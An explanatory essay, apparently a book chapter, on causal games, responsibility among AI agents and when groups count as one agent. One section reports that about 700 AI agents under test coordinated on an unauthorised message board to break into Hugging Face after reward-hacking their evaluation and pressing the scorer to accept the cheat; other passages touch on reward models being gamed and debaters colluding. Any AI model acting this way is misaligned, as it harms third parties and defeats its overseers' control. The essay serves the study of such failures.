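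Hammond and colleagues use the term "pre-policy intervention" for a change that agents learn of before choosing their policies, and represent it as an intervention on a mechanism variable. A post-policy intervention sets the decision itself, too late for the agents to adapt. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose their policies, so the lottery may take place on the same day in both cases.

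The game has other equilibria. In one, nobody goes to university and the average worker gets 5. In another, everybody goes and the average is 3.5. The announced lottery brings the average to 4.25 from any of the three, so its effect is −0.75, +0.25 or +0.75, depending on which equilibrium held before. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer causal questions about games with a set of values. To pick one value, we have to know how the agents were behaving.

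They also apply the method to a British proposal to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. The regulator expected customers to benefit on average. In a model with two insurers, based partly on market data, each insurer charges new customers £206, which is its own cost, and renewing customers £244 without the ban. When the insurers know about the ban before they set prices, one charges everyone £288 and the other charges everyone £250. The average customer's benefit, after subtracting the price, falls from £52 to about £23. In the model, 28% of customers never switch, so an insurer with many existing customers earns more by charging them a high price than by competing for new ones. Because the model has only two insurers and assumes they calculate prices perfectly, the result is more a warning about the proposal than a forecast.

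Some agents may know of a change while others don't. For example, a company could tell its own purchasing agents about a new audit without telling its suppliers' agents. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory of causal games to such cases by letting each agent respond to any subset of the changes.

Language-model agents complicate the idea of fixing a policy. Their weights stay the same during a job, but one agent can respond immediately to a change described in its context, while another may behave as before until the next training run. Assuming that these agents play an equilibrium is also risky, so it is safer for the company to test directly by making the same change twice, once with the other agents informed and once without.

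### Copies of one model

The hiring system and the worker affect each other's policies, but two agents' choices can also agree when neither responds to the other. Suppose the two invoice agents run the same model, and 30% of fraudulent invoices always fool it. Both copies approve those invoices and reject the other fraudulent ones. If A has approved a fraudulent invoice, B will certainly approve it too. But if an engineer forces A to approve a fraudulent invoice picked at random, B still approves it with probability 0.3, because A's choice doesn't affect B's.

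A second copy of an agent is therefore a poor check on the first. If the company required both approvals, two agents that each missed 30% of frauds independently would let 9% through, while two copies would miss the same frauds and let 30% through.

The company's real system pays an invoice after a single approval. Suppose both copies approve a fraudulent one. If an engineer changes A's approval to a rejection, B's approval still releases the money. The developer can prevent the payment by retraining the model to recognise this kind of fraud, because both copies then reject the invoice. Changing one run is therefore a different intervention from changing the shared policy. A causal game normally gives each decision its own mechanism variable, but for copies it makes more sense to draw one mechanism variable with arrows to both decisions.

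Some people object that the dependence between copies isn't causal, since nothing passes from A to B. An agent that reasons "if I reject this, my copy will too" is treating its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, like the model that opened a box and became certain that the prize was inside.

The shared policy is an ordinary common cause of both choices, so a developer can change both by changing the weights. Run A still has no influence over run B, so the objection holds only for what the agents themselves can do.

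The reply is less convincing when two copies receive identical inputs and pick their words without any randomness. Both copies then do the same calculation, so their outputs can differ only if a computer makes an error. This is closer to a logical connection, like the one between the two agents that ranked the number of bicycles in opposite ways. We can overwrite one copy's output, but we can't change the result of the calculation for only one of them.

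Most copies in use see different contexts and sample their words at random, so they agree only to some extent. Engineers can measure how much they agree by giving many copies the same cases. One run can also affect later ones if the developer trains the model on it, because the update changes the weights that every later copy uses.

### Dividing an effect among agents that respond

When agents do respond to one another, part of an action's effect passes through other agents' choices. Suppose a coding agent submits a change without running the tests. A reviewing agent notices and reads the code carefully. If the coding agent had run the tests, the reviewer would have skimmed the code. These are invented chances that a serious bug gets through:

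| | Reviewer reads carefully | Reviewer skims |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent skips the tests | 5% | 20% |
| Coding agent runs the tests | 2% | 6% |

Running the tests would have raised the chance of a bug from 5% to 6%, even though tests lower that chance whichever way the reviewer reads. If an engineer made the coding agent run the tests and held the reviewer's behavior fixed, the chance would instead fall to 2%.

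*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou et al., 2024) defines the part of an action's effect that passes through chosen agents. The definition keeps the original action but has the chosen agents act as they would have if that action had been different. Here, the coding agent still skips the tests, but the reviewer skims, as it would have if the tests had been run. The chance of a bug rises from 5% to 20%, so the effect through the reviewer is 15 percentage points. This is a nested counterfactual, like the one that defines a path-specific objective.

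Actually running the tests then lowers the chance from 20% to 6%, a fall of 14 points, so the two parts add up to the total of +1. But the size of each part depends on which change we make first. If we first run the tests while the reviewer still reads carefully, the tests contribute −3 and the reviewer's response contributes +4. The Shapley value averages over both orders, which gives −8.5 for the tests and +9.5 for the response. Triantafyllou and colleagues later used it to divide the part of an effect that passes through several agents among those agents.

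The company can work out what to do from the table, but not from any split of the total. It should have the coding agent run the tests and stop the reviewer from becoming less careful when it sees them, which lowers the chance of a bug to 2%.

### Agents that weigh their own responsibility

An agent could also consider its share of responsibility before it acts. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) illustrates this with two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. They crash if neither stops. Car 1 fails to stop in 20% of attempts and car 2 in 60%, so if both brake, they still crash with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

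Suppose neither brakes. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the chance of a crash if that group keeps to its choice and the other cars do all they can to prevent one:

| Who keeps to the choice of driving on | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both cars | 1 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The Shapley value then splits the responsibility between the two cars. Car 1 gets (0.48 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.64 and car 2 gets (0.08 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.24. The total is 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. Car 1 bears more because it was more likely to be able to stop.

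Each agent then maximises

expected payoff − λ × degree of responsibility

where λ sets how much responsibility matters to it. Suppose braking costs each car 1 in lost time, and leave aside the damage to the cars themselves. By Mu and Najib's formula, a car that brakes has a degree of 0. If car 1 drives on, its degree is 0.64 when car 2 also drives on and 0.48 when car 2 brakes. Car 2's degrees in the same situations are 0.24 and 0.08.

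If λ is 0, neither car brakes and they crash. If λ is 5, car 1 saves at least 5 × 0.48 = 2.4 by braking, so it brakes. Car 2 would then save only 5 × 0.08 = 0.4, so it drives on, and the chance of a crash is 0.2. Both cars brake only if λ is above 12.5.

It seems sensible for the car with the better brakes to stop. But the measure gives car 2 a smaller share because its brakes are bad, which weakens its owner's reason to repair them. To avoid this, designers would have to also model the earlier decision about repairs.

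The measure does handle backup causes. If both invoice agents approve a fraudulent invoice, each gets a share of 0.5. But the shares shrink quickly as agents are added. If 700 agents act and any one of them would be enough to cause the outcome, each agent's share is 1/700, and a penalty that would deter a single agent would have little effect on any of them once divided. This is partly offset if the agents are copies of the same model, because all 700 small penalties would push the same weights during training.

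Another approach is to ask what a whole group could have done. *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kerkhove, 2025) reports a proof that a group of agents is a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent that outcome. All 700 agents together had such a strategy, and no smaller group did. The proof covers only models without randomness or loops, and Kerkhove notes that such models can't represent agents whose choices depend on each other.

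### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

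Removing any one of those agents might have changed nothing. The online discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes an agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part, but the attack went ahead without it.

A toy model shows how this can happen, and which changes might have mattered more. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of making any given discovery, and the agents share what they find. These figures are invented and don't describe the real attack.

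| Change | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| Remove one agent | 99.7% |
| Remove 600 agents | 25% |
| Make every agent ten times less likely to make each discovery | 13% |
| Prevent the agents from sharing | 0.07% |

Without sharing, a single agent has to make all three discoveries, and each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. Closing the message board therefore has a much larger effect than removing 600 agents. But the last row holds the agents' policies fixed. Agents that found the board closed might look for another way to communicate, which would make the effect smaller. The toy model also treats each agent's discoveries as independent of the others', although copies of one model tend to miss the same things.

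According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), the incident was mainly the work of one internal research model running under reduced safeguards. The shared policy was therefore an important common cause of the agents' agreement, though they also influenced each other through the board. Their behaviour resembled reward hacking. According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), they found a way to cheat on their evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

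OpenAI found that the behaviour began in its research environment more than two months before the break-in and considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Its staff could therefore have intervened well before July, which makes their inaction a better candidate for a but-for cause than any single agent's choice. Whether it was one depends on what they would have done and whether that would have worked.

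The outside investigators couldn't determine where the behaviour came from. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, and that they spent a total of six days at the company. They could describe how the agents worked together, but the behaviour had formed weeks before the period they examined.

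METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants answered. Most are causal, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes.

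Nobody can answer these questions from the logs alone. To test a training run's effect, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without it and see whether the behaviour still appeared. To test the message board's effect, it could rerun the agents many times in a sealed copy of the environment, both with and without the board. The agents would have to be free to respond to the change, because replaying the other agents' recorded actions would show what the board contributed to this particular attack, but not whether closing it would prevent the next one.

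## When does a system, or a group of systems, count as one agent?

About 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. We could count them as 700 agents or as one agent with 700 parts, and the choice affects whom to blame and what to change. So far we have defined an agent as any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. That definition doesn't help much here, because we can easily read a goal into almost anything. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a valve would, so we could say that reducing the flow is its goal.

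In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal test for agency. A system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe fails the test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit passes because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

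### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Seeing the mouse go right doesn't show that it is after the cheese, since it may simply always turn right. An experimenter can find out by changing how the world works:

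| Change | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | If it goes left | What a cheese-seeking mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | Goes right |
| The cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Goes left |
| The mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Goes left |

The mouse must have a chance to learn of each change, so the experimenter keeps the change in place over many trials and records the mouse's behaviour once it has settled.

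Two further experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means. In the first, the mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up. It then has no reason to respond to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. In the second, the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, so it should stop responding to the location of the cheese too. A system that still responded would have some reason other than the effects of its choice.

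The same kind of experiment can reveal an incentive that is missing from a diagram. If the recommender's click predictor learns from past clicks, a change in how users react to political posts will change the predictor, and therefore which posts the system chooses. By this test, the system is influencing opinions to pursue its goal.

### Which part adapts?

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts.

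A language-model agent is a harder case. Its weights are as fixed as the thermostat's wiring, but it may stop escalating tickets if its context includes a notice that the specialists are on strike. We could call this a change of policy, or the same policy applied to a new observation. A commenter on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* objects that there is no clear boundary between the rules and the ordinary variables in such a model. The commenter would prefer a narrower word than "agent", such as "consequentialist", for what the definition captures.

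The result also depends on which variables we include. If a researcher records the mouse's choice and position but not the cheese, the mouse will seem to want to be on the right. Kenton and colleagues accept that decisions and goals exist only relative to a choice of variables. Their procedure can also miss an agent whose action affects its own utility only by changing how another agent chooses its policy.

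### From one agent to a group

Jørgensen and colleagues extend the idea to groups. They count a group as a collective agent if we can successfully predict its joint behaviour by treating it as one agent with one goal. Its members don't need a leader or a shared goal.

To test this, we compare a detailed causal game, which includes every member, with a simple one in which the group is a single agent. Three things connect them:

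1. Each variable in the simple model gets its own group of detailed variables, as in constructive abstraction.
2. A value map τ turns the values of those detailed variables into a value of the simple one. For example, it could turn a thousand purchases into one total.
3. An intervention map ω turns a change in the detailed rules into a change in the simple rules. For example, it could turn a tax on 300 citizens into one change in their country's goal.

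As in any causal abstraction, the simple model is valid if both models predict the same distribution under matching interventions. Here the interventions act on mechanism variables, so the agents in both models can respond to them. The models must also agree when nobody intervenes. If the agents could settle into several equilibria, both models must allow the same set of distributions. The group is a collective agent if the abstraction is valid and the group's policy in the simple model is a best response, under some utility, to every setting of the other rules.

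A group whose members share a goal doesn't always count as one agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 if they both choose 1, both get 1 if they both choose 0, and otherwise they get nothing. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck both choosing 0 because neither gains by switching alone, so the one-agent model makes a wrong prediction. If each agent instead assumes that the other will respond to its choice, both choose 1, and the pair counts as one agent.

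Kenton and colleagues' procedure makes the opposite mistake when a human and a robot assistant have the same utility, because it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The researchers acknowledge this error and leave correcting it to future work.

### The actor and the critic

Many reinforcement learning systems combine an actor, which chooses an action, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Neither part maximises reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)², which depends only on how accurate the prediction is.

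Here is a case with invented numbers. Action 0 leads to state B with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7, and otherwise the result is state A. The chance of a reward is 0.1 in state A and 0.9 in state B. An accurate critic predicts:

Action 0: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

Action 1: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66

The actor therefore picks action 1. If we swap the rewards of the two states, the critic's predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor picks action 0. But if we swap the rewards and keep the critic's old predictions, the actor still picks action 1. The actor responds to the reward only through the critic, whereas the pair always picks the action with the higher expected reward.

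By the path criterion, an agent has an incentive to control the state only if the state lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. The actor's utility depends on its action and the critic's prediction, while the critic's prediction directly affects its own error. The state lies on neither path. Analysing the parts separately therefore finds no incentive to control the state, although the system as a whole clearly acts to bring about the state with more reward. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a version of this problem in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive diagrams.

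Kenton and colleagues suggested a simpler diagram that makes the incentive visible using only the action, the state and the reward, but didn't justify the simplification. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is valid. They remove the critic and leave the other three variables unchanged. The action is the same in both models whatever the probabilities of the states and rewards, and the single agent in the simpler model maximises reward.

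The proof assumes a perfectly accurate critic, and it covers changes to the world but not to the critic. If an engineer overwrites the critic's predictions, the actor's choice changes, but the simple model has no critic and so cannot represent this intervention. The actor and critic therefore count as one reward-maximising agent only as long as nobody interferes with either of them.

RLHF could produce the same pattern, with the language model as the actor and the reward model as the critic. If a developer keeps retraining the reward model on new ratings, the two models together will tend to maximise the actual ratings, possibly by influencing the people who give them.

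### When a group can't be an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be agents in any interesting sense. They call an agent non-trivial if, given the same observations, it behaves differently under at least two settings of the other rules. A group isn't a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

- The simple model is a valid abstraction, and every setting of its rules matches some setting of the detailed ones.
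- The summary of what the group observes loses no information.
- Each member follows a fixed rule that stays the same however the other rules change.

Members that never adapt can't form a group that does. The second condition matters because a simple model can make fixed rules look adaptive. Suppose a set of programs escalates every hard billing ticket and keeps every hard technical one, but the model records only that a ticket is hard. If billing tickets fall from 70% of the hard ones to 20%, the share of hard tickets that the group escalates also falls from 70% to 20%. In the model, the group appears to have changed its policy, although none of the programs changed.

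This gives little reassurance about language-model agents. With frozen weights, each agent follows a fixed rule that maps its full context to its next words. But to satisfy the second condition, the simple model would have to keep every detail of those contexts, so it would lose most of its simplicity.

### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, to measure how closely a group resembles one agent. Each country votes on how much pollution to produce. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world total. The researchers then reduced the citizens' gains by varying amounts, as a tax might, and calculated the new equilibrium.

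In the simple model, each country is one agent with the utility

U = A × q − B × q² − D × Q²

where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world total, and A, B and D are numbers that describe its goal. A neural network learned to translate the changes for individual citizens into changes in the countries' goals. The researchers trained it on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the changes, averaged over many draws in the case of the random dictator. The errors below are average absolute errors, added up over the five countries:

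| Voting rule | How the country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | Payments make it best for citizens to report their preferences honestly, and the country maximises their total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | The country takes the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

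The VCG result was certain in advance because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility. The one-agent model is therefore exactly right, and the small error comes from learning the translation. The median voting result is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed in this way.

The one-agent model fails under a random dictator because the country's goal changes with each draw. On any single occasion, one citizen decides and the country behaves exactly like one agent. But suppose a country's three citizens would choose pollution levels of 1, 2 and 9. The median is always 2, while the dictator's choice could be any of the three, and no single prediction is close to all of them. The model did worse than the baseline even though the researchers calculated part of each country's goal directly from its citizens' preferences to make learning easier.

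To count as one agent, a group needs a goal that stays the same from one occasion to the next. A model that drew each country's goal at random on every occasion could reproduce the spread of results, but it would be strange to say that such a country pursues a goal of its own.

### How much does a good fit show?

A low error is weaker evidence of agency than it seems. In the simple model's equilibrium, each country's pollution satisfies

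q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

For any five pollution levels, we can solve this for five values of A/B that produce exactly them. The network also receives the changes for every citizen in the world when it sets each country's goal. It could therefore learn to reproduce any pattern of pollution that depends predictably on those changes, whether or not the countries pursue goals.

A stricter test would let each country's goal depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the country responds as predicted when other countries change. The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the changes, so it would also help to compare the one-agent model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without any goals.

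The same problem affects causal abstraction in general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a proof that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if we put no limits on the translation between the two. A claim that a group is one agent therefore means little unless we limit the translation before we look at the data.

The choice of utility leaves even more freedom. As Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge, anything counts as an agent if we assign it a constant utility, because every action is then equally good. Requiring the agent to be non-trivial excludes the rock, but it doesn't exclude a system that changes its behaviour for no reason, since each change is optimal under a constant utility.

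*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a better safeguard by comparing a policy with the most random policies that achieve a given level of utility. This measures how unlikely the policy's performance is to be an accident. If the utility is constant, the policy scores zero, because completely random behaviour would achieve the same utility.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems right about the variables and utility, because someone has to choose them. But once we have fixed them, the prediction can fail, as it did for the random dictator.

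### What philosophers ask for

Philosophers usually require more of a group agent than predictable behaviour. According to Christian List and Philip Pettit, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. A group can meet this definition even if its members don't share beliefs or desires. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that many AI systems seem to meet the definition readily, and that List and Pettit's standard example of an agent is a simple robot.

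Michael Bratman and others instead base group agency on shared intentions. The countries that use VCG would probably fail this test, because their citizens only report what they want and may never think of themselves as acting together, yet they pass the behavioural test perfectly. The behavioural test seems sufficient for predicting what a group will do. It is less clearly sufficient for holding the group responsible, since a group can be predictable even if nothing in it could consider a reason to act differently.

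### Groups of language models

Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying their test to language-model agents but don't do so. One use would be in AI debate, a safety method in which two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method depends on the debaters opposing each other, so it could fail if they came to act as one agent with a different goal.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, comes closer to a test. Groups of language models played a guessing game in which they couldn't communicate and got very little feedback about the group's result. Riedl measured whether the group's behaviour carried information that the separate agents' behaviour didn't. Giving each agent a persona created stable differences between the agents. When the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do, their contributions began to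 complement one another toward the goal. So a prompt can make a group of agents more integrated. But Riedl's measure concerns patterns of information, and doesn't test whether modelling the group as one agent correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

For the Hugging Face agents, researchers could run such a test in a sealed copy of the environment. The agents were trying to get a scorer to accept their cheating, so the researchers could change what the scorer accepts and see whether the group redirects its work, as the mouse does when the cheese moves. That alone wouldn't distinguish one agent from 700 agents with similar aims. A better experiment would penalize whichever member of the group takes a step the plan requires. If the group were a single agent, it would still take the step when the plan's benefit outweighed the penalty, while separate agents might each leave it to the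 others.

### Blaming the group or its members

If a group acts as one agent, we can ask whether its action caused an outcome before we examine its members. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2026), in *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures*, prove that a causal dependency in the simple model implies one in the detailed model. So if the outcome depends on the group's action, it also depends on what the members did. But it may depend only on all of their actions together, as when any one of 700 agents would have been enough to cause it.

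*The Hermon Moment* (2026) describes a group of AI agents in which one was a major coordinator but didn't control the whole project. It warns that people may later blame such a visible leader even if most of the group's agency came from elsewhere.

Groups that fail the test can still deserve blame. The fishermen who destroyed their fish stock didn't act as one agent, since one agent with their combined interests would have fished less. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose treating them as one, but this describes what they could have achieved together, not how they behaved. Whether such groups bear moral responsibility is still disputed. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives the debate over the German people's responsibility for atrocities in the Second World War as the classic example, and treats the corporation as the standard case of a group that is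 an agent in law.

The distinction mainly helps engineers decide what to repair. If 700 agents act independently, correcting or removing the worst should reduce the damage roughly in proportion. If they act as one, the rest may take over the missing agents' work. In the actor-critic system, each part does exactly what its designers intended, so engineers would have to change the badly chosen reward. Replacing either part with a better version would make the pair pursue that reward more effectively.
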